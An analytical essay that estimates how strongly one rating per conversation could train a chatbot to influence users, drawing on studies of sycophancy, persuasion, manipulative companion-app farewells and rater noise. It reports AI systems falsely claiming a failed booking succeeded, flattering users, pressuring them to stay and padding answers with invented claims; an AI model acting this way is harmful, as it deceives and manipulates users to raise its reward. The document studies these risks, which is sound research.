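# Can a chatbot learn to influence its users from one rating per conversation? Estimating the training signal

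## The training set-up and the sceptical argument

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes its replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to probabilities it computes. Developers first train the model to predict text and then adjust it with feedback on what it writes. Much of that feedback has come from paid annotators, but developers are increasingly interested in getting it from users, through star ratings, thumbs-ups, or whether the person comes back. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three attractions of user feedback: the data cost nothing, satisfied users are good for business, and the model can adapt to each person's tastes.

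A conversation-level reward is a single number given to a whole conversation. Training on it makes a model produce more of whatever tends to come before a high number. That includes good answers and, plausibly, compliments or false assurances that the job is done. Sceptics commonly reply that one number per conversation is too weak a signal for any model to learn to give such compliments or assurances. This claim is quantitative, so it can be checked for a given training run, but that first requires knowing what training does with the number.

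### From a rating to a change in the model

Researchers call the model under training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. The usual way to train it on a reward is a policy gradient, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, writes in roughly this form:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

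Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, R for the reward, b for a baseline, a_t for the token the model wrote at position t, and s_t for everything in the conversation before it. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make a_t more likely after s_t. The factor in front sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one.

Suppose four users rate their conversations 5, 4, 4 and 1 stars. If the average, 3.5, is the baseline, the differences from it, called advantages, are +1.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −2.5. Say the five-star conversation contained a compliment in the second message, a correct explanation of a tax form in the fourth and a joke at the end. Every token of all three gets +1.5 and becomes a little more likely. If the one-star user got an equally correct explanation but was having a bad day, every token of that explanation still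 gets −2.5.

The method relies on differences in ratings across many conversations, because it does not identify what earned the rating in any one of them. If conversations with compliments score higher on average than those without, the upward pushes on complimenting outweigh the downward ones. If compliments make no difference, the pushes cancel, given enough conversations. The model can learn this way without a theory of its users or a plan.

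The baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and only reduces its random spread. Some popular algorithms, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), get a baseline by making several attempts at the same prompt and comparing each attempt with the others. But developers can't rerun a conversation with a live user. If they train on live ratings, they can use a batch average, as in the example above, but this leaves differences between users in the signal as noise. Or they can train a second network to predict the rating from the conversation so far, which removes only the differences that the network predicts.

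Equal credit for all tokens is also standard in multi-turn training with GRPO. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a version in which every token the model generates in an interaction receives the same advantage, while text from outside the model, such as the user's messages in a chat, is used as context but not trained on. The main exception to equal credit is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network to predict the outcome again at each token, so different tokens get different credit.

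### The user as listener and judge

When a model trains on mathematics problems, a program can compare its final answer with the correct one, which nothing the model writes can change. A chat user, however, reads every message before rating the conversation, so the rating can depend on how those messages have affected the user's mood, beliefs, expectations and attachments. Together, these make up the user state.

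Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew this as a causal diagram for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos a person sees. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's later interests, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. They stress that the reward function stays intact, since a click counts the same before and after the user's interests change. The change is in the user, who is part of the system's environment. The same reasoning applies when the reward comes from star ratings instead of clicks.

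How much room this leaves for influence depends on whose judgement counts, and when. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob rates being shown it at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If each step is scored by Bob's judgement at that step, the total includes the initial −100, and influencing him is the best policy only when the interaction runs for more than two steps. If the final Bob judges every step, his earlier objection is not counted, and influencing him is the best policy even in an interaction of one step. Carroll and colleagues call this second arrangement "carte blanche" for influence, and they class ordinary training on human preferences as close to it. A rating at the end of a chat seems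 closer still, because the user gives it after the conversation has already had a chance to influence them.

Influence is often welcome. A tutor who clears up a confusion changes the student's beliefs, and a high rating then reflects good teaching. The term learned influence covers only behaviour that training has made more frequent because it changes the user state, or what the user believes about the answer, in a way that raises the rating without improving the answer. One chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to say that a booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed. The simulated users could not see the error and were pleased.

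### Incentive and learning

Showing that a reward favours influence does not show that training will find the influencing behaviour and strengthen it, and a fair amount of the literature argues only that the incentive exists. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) warned of "feedback tampering", in which an agent manipulates a person into giving it more positive feedback. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), systems that train on human approval probably have an incentive to get it by any means possible. Under the formal definition in Carroll and colleagues, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would have under a system that did nothing. This definition concerns the best possible policy and does not account for noise or limited data.

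*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between having an incentive for a behaviour and learning the behaviour. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner does come to show the behaviour more often than chance. A learner can fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, because other incentives dominate, or by luck. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly distinguish influence that is "learnable" from influence that a policy "exploits", and note that learnability is necessary but not sufficient for exploitation.

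An algorithm can keep an incentive hidden if it gets no feedback on the later effects of its actions. A policy gradient on conversation-level reward does get that feedback, at least within one conversation, because the final rating reflects the effects of every earlier message and is credited to every token. So a sceptic about chatbots can hardly argue that the incentive to influence users is hidden, and has to argue instead that the signal is too weak for a chatbot to learn to pursue it.

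Experiments on toy recommenders give that position some support. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site on which showing a topic raises users' interest in it. They compared ordinary training with a method that runs twenty learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Users' interests drifted faster and further under the second method, but the extra drift appeared only among learners whose predictions were more than 60% accurate. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained an algorithm on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, making thirty recommendations to each. For every user except the centrist, it learned to identify the user's leaning, then to show articles from the opposite side, which hardened the user's views in this simulation, and finally to show articles from the user's own side, which the user then clicked.

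A footnote about the algorithm weakens this result as evidence against the sceptic. The experimenters chose simple Q-learning because it provably converges on the optimal policy. They avoided deep Q-learning, which is more viable at industrial scale, because it might have settled on a good, harmless policy even when a better, manipulative one was available. A sceptic can accept that the result shows what the best policy in that small world looks like, and that a learner guaranteed to reach it does so.

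### Russell, Groff and the simpler explanation

The sceptical argument arose from a dispute about social media. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm built to maximise clicks does best by making its users more predictable, because it can then show them items they are sure to click. Because people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this sense, the algorithm learns to push users towards extremes, modifying their minds as it would any other part of its environment. Russell presented this as already happening, with the resurgence of fascism among its consequences.

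Zach Groff disagreed on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), he accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would in principle behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be "swamped" by noise and by the gain from showing people what they would click on anyway. Later in the thread, he added that news channels change their viewers through long exposure, and that an algorithm has to recommend a great many videos to expose someone for long. The clicks on those videos should then count for far more in the reward than any later change in the person.

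A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation for what Russell had described. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. They may well become more extreme as a result, but the algorithm's reward is immediate and doesn't depend on that change. Groff said he favoured this explanation too. Another commenter objected that it makes no difference whether an algorithm radicalises people "intentionally". In reply, reallyeli asked, without appealing to intentions, whether training would still select an algorithm that serves extreme content if that content did *not* make people more predictable, and guessed that it would.

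This is a good test, and Kasirzadeh and Evans later wrote essentially the same one into their definition. On their account, a recommender exploits its users if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. A recommender can shift preferences without meeting that definition. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated one recommender that looked ahead and another that served only the user's current tastes. The forward-looking one drove preferences towards a single spot, and the short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree, although it was not optimising for the future. The paper, which Russell co-authored, concedes that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

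The simpler explanation applies only partly to chatbots. A recommender gets a click for each item, so extreme content can be rewarded immediately, whereas a chatbot in this set-up gets one rating for the whole conversation. A compliment in the second message can raise that rating only through something that lasts until the end, such as the user's mood, the user's opinion of the answer, or the later course of the conversation. Groff also distinguished changing what people want from merely giving them information. He read Russell as claiming that algorithms change what people want, and asked what evidence supported this. The distinction matters less for ratings, because a false belief that the flight is booked can raise a rating just as well as a new preference can.

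### Four premises

Restated for chatbots, the sceptical argument has four premises:

1. Rewards are sparse. A conversation of many hundreds of tokens ends in one number.
2. Raters are noisy. Much of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with what the model did.
3. The effect of a changed user state on the rating is small beside the effect of answer quality.
4. Early moves in a conversation are hard to credit for a rating that arrives at the end.

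The premises about noise and small effects are Groff's, while the other two are familiar complaints in research on reinforcement learning. All the premises concern the ratio of the average update towards a behaviour to the random spread of that update, and none implies that there is no signal. The ratio improves as conversations accumulate, so whether the signal is "swamped" depends on the sample size.

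Sparse rewards make learning harder. Lambert notes that updates vary more when rewards are sparse, with many samples at 0 or 1 instead of close together. But it is not unusual to learn from one number at the end of a long sequence. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Model, All Roles* that AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, learned from wins and losses. The relevant evidence is how many rated conversations go into the training run and how many go into each update.

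Noise in the ratings can be random or systematic. Random noise, such as a user giving one star because their train was late, averages out over many conversations. But if users consistently give an extra star to a chatbot that agrees with them, more data will reinforce that bias. The premise that ratings are noisy supports the sceptic to the extent that the noise is random. To estimate how much of it is random, one could collect several ratings of the same conversation, measure how far they disagree, and then check whether the raters share a preference for something other than quality.

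To measure how much a behaviour such as complimenting the user affects ratings, researchers would add it to some conversations at random, withhold it from others and compare the average ratings. Simply comparing ratings between conversations that happen to contain compliments and those that don't would mislead, because cheerful users may both attract compliments and rate generously.

The comparison to answer quality also has a problem. A policy gradient adjusts every behaviour at once rather than choosing the most rewarding one, so a large effect of good answers does not cancel a small effect of flattery, though variation in answer quality does make the small effect harder to detect. One behaviour displaces another only if the two compete. Carroll and colleagues describe an "opportunity cost" of influence, the reward a system forgoes while influencing someone. A recommender cannot avoid this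 cost, because a slot that holds an article meant to change the user cannot also hold the article the user most wants. A chatbot, however, can put a compliment and a correct answer in the same message. Groff's second point therefore seems weaker here, but it still applies to influence that takes many turns or makes the answer worse.

The worry about early moves has direct support. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a single advantage for a whole sequence as simple and robust, but says it may be slow to pass credit to early steps that mattered. To find out how slow, a training run would need to compare one reward at the end with finer-grained credit, on a task where early replies change the user. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this in *MICA*, using emotional-support conversations. They argue that a score for the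 whole dialogue does not reliably identify which turns helped, so their method credits each turn with the improvement it produces in a simulated user. On a 32-billion-parameter model, their method raised the score on a test of empathy from 68.9 to 84.2, while GRPO, which uses one outcome per dialogue, raised it to 73.6. On an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the score from 13.3 to 33.7. The coarse signal was clearly worse, but it still taught the models something about changing a user's state.

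Jiang and colleagues had one model play both sides of conversations between people with conflicting goals, with up to five turns each and a single reward at the end. With plain PPO, the updates varied more as the number of turns grew, so they passed the reward back in two stages, first across turns and then across the tokens within each turn. After one pass through about 3,200 training samples, the model scored higher than the untrained one on persuasion, which the reward did not measure. In both experiments, however, language models played the people and supplied the scores. Such scores are probably steadier than the ratings of tired or distracted customers, so the results count against the premise about early moves but do little to weaken the one about noisy raters.

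## Naming the behaviour and estimating how far it moves the rating

The premise that influence has little effect on ratings is hard to judge in general, because the effect depends so much on what the chatbot does. An estimate therefore starts with one specific behaviour and a hypothesis about how it would raise the reward. "Manipulation" is too broad, because two people reading the same transcript may disagree about whether it contains any. "Tells the user they were right in a quarrel" is better, because a reader can mark each conversation as containing it or not, and the chatbot could plausibly have replied either way.

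### Three routes to a higher reward

The most direct way a chatbot can raise its rating is with a single reply. It might praise the user's business plan, or say that a booking has gone through when it hasn't, and the user is still pleased or reassured when the rating box appears.

Influence can also work across turns, when an early message changes how the user judges a later one. For example, if a chatbot says in its second message that most accountants get the user's tax question wrong, its explanation in the sixth message may seem impressive, even though it would have given the same explanation without that remark. It might also persuade the user of a false premise early on, so that a later answer built on that premise looks right.

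Finally, influence can work across sessions. A lonely user becomes attached to the chatbot, comes back every evening and rates it generously. However, a rating given at the end of one conversation contains no payoff from this route. Write R₁ and R₂ for the ratings of a user's Monday and Tuesday conversations. The update from the two together is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R_1-b)\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{Mon}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;+\;(R_2-b)\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{Tue}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

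If an affectionate message on Monday leads the user to give Tuesday's conversation five stars instead of four, the extra star is part of R₂, which multiplies only Tuesday's tokens, so Monday's message gets no credit for it. The extra star increases the weight on Tuesday's tokens whether or not they are affectionate, so on average it doesn't favour affection there either.

If affectionate messages also raise Monday's own rating, training will strengthen them for that reason, and some users will still become attached as a by-product. This is also how reallyeli explains extreme recommendations.

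Training rewards attachment itself only if the developer rewards something that spans sessions, such as return visits or the sum of a user's ratings over a month. Model selection can also favour attachment, for example if a developer tries several versions of a chatbot for a few weeks each and keeps the one with the highest ratings at the end. Krueger and colleagues used similar selection on their simulated news site.

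### What goes into a rating

For the two routes that a conversation-level rating can reward, it helps to split the rating of conversation *i* into four parts:

$$R_i = Q_i + U_i + L_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Q is the quality of the answer, meaning the rating a well-informed, unhurried judge would give it. U is the amount the user state adds to or subtracts from the rating, including through mistaken beliefs about the answer. L is the rater's general leniency, since some people give everything five stars and others never do. ε is random noise, such as the effect of a late train. Adding these terms is a simplification, because a flattered user may forgive a bad answer more than they reward a good one, but it is good enough for estimating an average effect.

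The effect size of a behaviour is then

$$d = \frac{\Delta Q + \Delta U}{\sigma_R}$$

where ΔQ and ΔU are the average changes that the behaviour causes in the first two parts, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars and a compliment adds 0.12 stars on average, d is 0.1. The same formula works for thumbs, counted as 1 or 0. With 80% thumbs-up the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so a behaviour that lifts the share to 84% also has a d of 0.1.

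Training responds to the sum of ΔQ and ΔU. A false report that the flight is booked makes the answer worse, so ΔQ is negative, but training will still strengthen the behaviour if ΔU more than offsets that loss. A behaviour counts as learned influence only if its gain comes from ΔU.

Leniency and noise do not appear in the numerator. A user's leniency is set before the conversation starts, and the chatbot draws its reply at random given the conversation so far, so among conversations that have gone the same way up to that point, generous and harsh raters are equally likely to get the behaviour. Both terms still widen the spread of ratings, which makes d smaller.

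### Approval ratings in real use

The largest study of influence in real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. It used a language model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations by their potential to disempower users, that is, to lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. For example, if a user fears that some generic symptoms mean a rare disease, and Claude confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats, the conversation has severe potential for reality distortion, the study's term for the first of these. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary puts severe reality distortion at about 1 in 1,300 conversations and mild cases of each kind at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70.

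The finding on approval comes from a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a larger share of thumbs-up than the baseline for beliefs, values and actions. Where the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened, approval was well below the baseline when users had acted on Claude's script or adopted its value judgements, but above the baseline when they had adopted a false belief.

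This is a correlation, so it isn't direct evidence that influence raises ratings. Comparing flagged conversations with all the others gives ΔQ + ΔU, plus any difference in leniency between the two groups of users, plus any difference in answer quality unrelated to the flagged behaviour. Both extra terms could be large. People who ask a chatbot to make their romantic decisions may already think highly of it, and ordinary failures, such as code that doesn't run, may lower the average rating of the other conversations. The mix of topics is probably not the whole explanation, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all domains, but users also differ within a domain.

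The user's attitude may also affect both the classification and the rating. The classifier read the whole transcript, including the user's replies, so a grateful user who accepts everything could make a conversation look more disempowering and then click thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar effect in the other direction: signs that a user had acted against their values often included expressions of regret, which would explain the low approval of those conversations. They also note that each rating applies to an entire conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies.

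In another test, they did compare different replies to the same message. They had Claude write 360 artificial conversations designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used a reward model to choose among them. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen changed little when the model chose from larger sets. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so the result doesn't give ΔU for real users. But it is evidence against assuming that the higher approval in the thumbs data becomes a training signal of the same size.

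### Flattery in personal disputes

Experiments avoid the problem of differing users by randomly assigning who gets the behaviour. The most useful ones here concern sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified, and the others to a version instructed to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants then rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 7, and the approving version scored 0.46 points higher.

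The regression tables make it possible to convert this to d. With two groups of about 400, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{400}+\tfrac{1}{400}} \approx 0.071\,\sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation of ratings within a group. The reported standard error is 0.100, so σ is about 1.4 points and d is about 0.33, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.30 for how likely participants said they were to use the chatbot again. It gives 0.64 for their belief that they had been in the right, so the conversation seems to have moved the user state about twice as far as it moved the rating.

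A gap of 0.33 standard deviations means that if you picked one rating at random from each group, the approving version's would be higher about 59% of the time, ignoring ties. Which version a person got explains less than 3% of the variation in ratings. Flattery is therefore a minor influence on any one rating, but over many conversations the gap is not negligible.

Cheng and colleagues also had 804 people imagine themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the community. Replies that took the poster's side scored 0.64 points higher (d of roughly 0.4). The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a similar experiment with 801 people, in which the gap was 0.90 points (d of roughly 0.5).

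The Reddit disputes are better evidence about ΔU than the live chats. In the live chats, no outsider judged who had been at fault, so some of the approving replies may have been correct. In the Reddit disputes, the better-rated reply was the worse answer by the community's standard. If that standard is right, ΔQ was negative and ΔU outweighed it. Participants in the live study praised the chatbot's objectivity about equally often whichever version they had talked to, so they do not seem to have noticed the difference.

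The experiment with the 0.90-point gap also has some bearing on influence across turns. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. The human label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points (d of about 0.36), so what people believe before they read an answer can change how they rate it. A chatbot might create such a belief by claiming to have checked its answer against specialist sources, but the experiment did not test whether that works as well as the label.

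Leniency also appears in the live study. Each extra point on a scale of attitudes to AI went with a quality rating about 0.28 points higher, so a two-point difference in attitude went with a larger difference in rating than flattery did. If people who like AI are also more willing to let it make their decisions, that alone could produce a correlation like the one in the thumbs data.

The estimate of 0.33 is probably high for ordinary chatbots. The experiment compared eight rounds of approval with eight rounds of disapproval. It had no neutral version because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot in training is more likely to vary between mild and strong approval, which should change ratings less. The 0.64-point gap was also for replies in an impersonal style. In a warm, chatty style the gap was only about 0.22 points (d of 0.13), though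 the difference between the styles could be due to chance. Finally, all of the conversations were about who was right in a personal conflict, where approval presumably matters more to the user than in a question about a spreadsheet.

### From a changed belief to a higher rating

Persuasion experiments have found large changes in users' opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. The most advanced models moved people's agreement with a policy by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters who had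 chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The AI out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points.

None of these figures is a d for a rated chatbot, because the outcome is a belief and not a rating. To affect the rating, the new belief would also have to make the user rate the conversation higher, and many beliefs won't. A user who wrongly believes that their flight is booked has a reason to give the chatbot an extra star, but one who has been persuaded to support a new railway has no obvious reason to. The persuasion results therefore show that chatbots can change the user state a good deal, but not how much that change would affect the rating.

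There is no such gap when the reward is what the chatbot is arguing for. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than those who had a neutral chat. With groups of 1,528 and 341 people, the reported interval implies a standard deviation of about 40 pence and a d of roughly 0.5. A developer who trained a chatbot on donations would have a strong signal, and the same may be true of sales or subscriptions.

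The 2026 experiments also asked people to rate their conversation partner, which is closer to a star rating. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it became 4.2 points less persuasive. Ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, and enjoyment fell by about 6. The unrestricted AI was therefore both more persuasive and better liked, but it also made about three times as many checkable claims, so some of its higher rating may have been fair credit for giving more information.

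It is unclear how much of the credit was deserved, because people had trouble telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. These are correlations, but they suggest that an answer padded with invented facts could get much the same rating as a well-researched one. Such an answer would be a case of influence within a single reply, with a negative ΔQ that the rater doesn't see.

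The 2025 experiments also suggest that d might be smaller for the variation a model produces by itself. Hackenburg and colleagues sampled at least twelve candidate replies at every turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open models and only about 0.6 for the most advanced ones, whose replies may have been too similar to leave much choice. Both figures are well below the total effect of a persuasive conversation. If flattery is similar, d could be nearer 0.1 than 0.3 early in training, though the analogy is loose and the figure is a guess. The value of d could also rise during training, since a model that has come to approve of most things may start to approve more strongly.

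### One farewell under different rewards

Manipulative farewells are the clearest case of a behaviour whose d depends on what the developer rewards. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye to chatbots 200 times in each of six companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The sixth, a wellness app, had no such replies.

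They then tested five such replies on 1,161 people. Participants chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes and said goodbye, and the companion answered with either a plain farewell (the control) or one of the five replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in a short exchange from a fictional app and reported how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives d for each reply compared with the control.

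| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says there is one more thing it wants to tell the user | 1.02 | 1.31 | −0.09 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

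The effects in the first two columns are much larger than any in the flattery experiments, and they would apply directly to a reward such as "the user wrote again after saying goodbye". Few developers would choose that reward. They are more likely to reward session length, and then the relevant spread is that of whole sessions. The line about one more thing kept people for 82 extra seconds on average, and the plea kept them for 26. If sessions have a standard deviation of ten minutes, those are d values of 0.14 and 0.04. The assumption that the effect is small therefore looks reasonable for session length, but it is badly wrong for whether the user wrote again, even though the behaviour is the same.

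A star rating might not reward these lines. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared the line about one more thing with a plain farewell and asked whether carrying on would be enjoyable. Expected enjoyment barely differed (d of 0.06 at most), although curiosity rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. Expected enjoyment is only a stand-in for a rating, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell in the earlier experiment, three quarters said again that they were leaving, and many seem to have stayed out of politeness.

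In the same experiment, the line worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so there was no sign that it needs earlier messages to prepare for it. For this behaviour at least, influence across turns seems to add nothing. That makes the signal easier to learn, because the reward comes right after the message that caused it.

Rewarding return visits would sort the five lines differently again. Rewarding session length would favour all of them. If people act on their stated intentions, rewarding return visits would count heavily against the plea and the grabbed arm, and hardly at all against the line about one more thing. The control farewell in the quitting experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some people off and made the manipulative lines look better. For flattery, rewards based on return visits and on ratings seem to agree, since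 the live study gave a d of about 0.3 for both. But neither research group observed whether anyone came back, so the figures for return visits are weaker evidence than those for ratings.

A delayed reward also gives influence time to wear off. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A rating box appears when the influence is freshest, but a subscription renewal may come after most of it has gone.

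Attachment could behave differently, because every new session can renew it. These experiments can't show whether it does, since each measured the effect of one or a few conversations with a stranger's chatbot. A developer who wants to reward return visits would need a randomised trial lasting weeks to estimate d for attachment. The trial would also have to measure how the effect varies between users, since a few heavy users could account for most of it.

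## Measuring the noise in the ratings

An effect size from an experiment already reflects the noise in that experiment's ratings. The 0.33 for flattery, for example, is a rise of 0.46 points divided by a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and part of that standard deviation is noise. A developer whose users rate in the same way should use 0.33 as it stands, because a further deduction would count the noise twice. But real users may rate more erratically than paid participants, so a developer needs to know how noisy their own ratings are. If flattery still raised ratings by 0.46 points but the standard deviation were 2 points, the effect size would fall to 0.23, and detecting the effect would take about twice as many conversations.

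### Who rates a conversation

Most conversations never get a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant with thumbs buttons under each reply. The developers clicked a thumb in about 120 of some 6,300 conversations (2%), and on 0.6% of turns. Nam and colleagues think that people aren't motivated to interrupt their work to rate a reply.

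A low rating rate leaves fewer ratings but doesn't make each one noisier. At 2%, a product with a million conversations a day would still collect 20,000 rated ones. The bigger problem is that users choose whether to rate. Sharma and colleagues warn that their thumbs data may over-represent conversations that went wrong. They add that as models improve and fewer people complain about basic failures, other kinds of conversation will make up more of the feedback. Satisfied users may also leave without giving feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper on learning from user conversations, gives this as the reason only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback.

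Self-selection can create a training signal even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose compliments make satisfied users more likely to rate a conversation but don't change what anyone thinks of the answer. Then 10,000 conversations might get 120 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down without compliments (60% positive), and 180 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down with them (69% positive). Training on the rated conversations would favour compliments. A developer can check for this effect by adding compliments to randomly chosen conversations and comparing how often users rate with and without them.

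### How often raters agree

Much of the data on rater agreement comes from comparisons, in which a person sees two replies and picks the one they prefer. Suppose a rater picks the better reply 65% of the time, where "better" means the one that raters would choose if their random errors averaged out. If each correct choice counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, a perfectly reliable rater averages 1, and this one averages 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

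Every preference in the data shrinks by the same factor, 0.30. If reliable raters would choose the flattering reply over the plain one in 55% of pairs, a lead of 10 percentage points, these raters will choose it in 51.5%, a lead of 3 points. Because the random spread of an average falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, detecting the smaller lead equally reliably takes about eleven times as many comparisons (1/0.30²).

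Developers can't observe directly how often a rater is right, but they can observe how often two raters agree. If each is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad (2q-1)^2 = 2A-1$$

The number of comparisons therefore grows by a factor of 1/(2A − 1). Raters who are right 65% of the time would agree on 54.5% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips.

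Recent figures are mostly better than that. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions, then judged them again three days later without seeing their first answers. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports how often people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above.

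| Judgements | Agreement | Implied share of correct choices | Comparisons needed, as a multiple of the noiseless case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on research reports (Lv and colleagues) | 71.4% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Same person after three days (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68.0% | 80% | 2.8 |
| The same, strong preferences only | 73.9% | 85% | 2.1 |
| The same, slight preferences only | 58.6% | 71% | 5.8 |
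| Which argument is more persuasive (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56.0% | 67% | 8.3 |
| Worked example | 54.5% | 65% | 11.1 |

The multiples are rough because, for example, the 2.8 rests on only 75 repeated judgements and could be anywhere between about 2 and 7. It may also be somewhat too high, because people could answer that the two replies were about the same, and switching to that answer would count as disagreement. Agreement also depends on how different the replies are. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the best two for each question, so their experts had a harder task than telling a good report from a bad one.

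Filtering out disagreement can make published agreement look much higher. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for over 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement). They calculated it after keeping only the three judgements of each pair that agreed most and dropping the pairs on which even those three differed widely. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), which used no such filter, all five judges gave the same label to only about a quarter of the items.

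All of these people were judging for a study or a dataset. To measure the noise in live ratings, a developer could show some users their own conversation again a few days later and ask for a second rating. The differences between the two ratings would directly estimate the random noise, though some users would remember their first answer.

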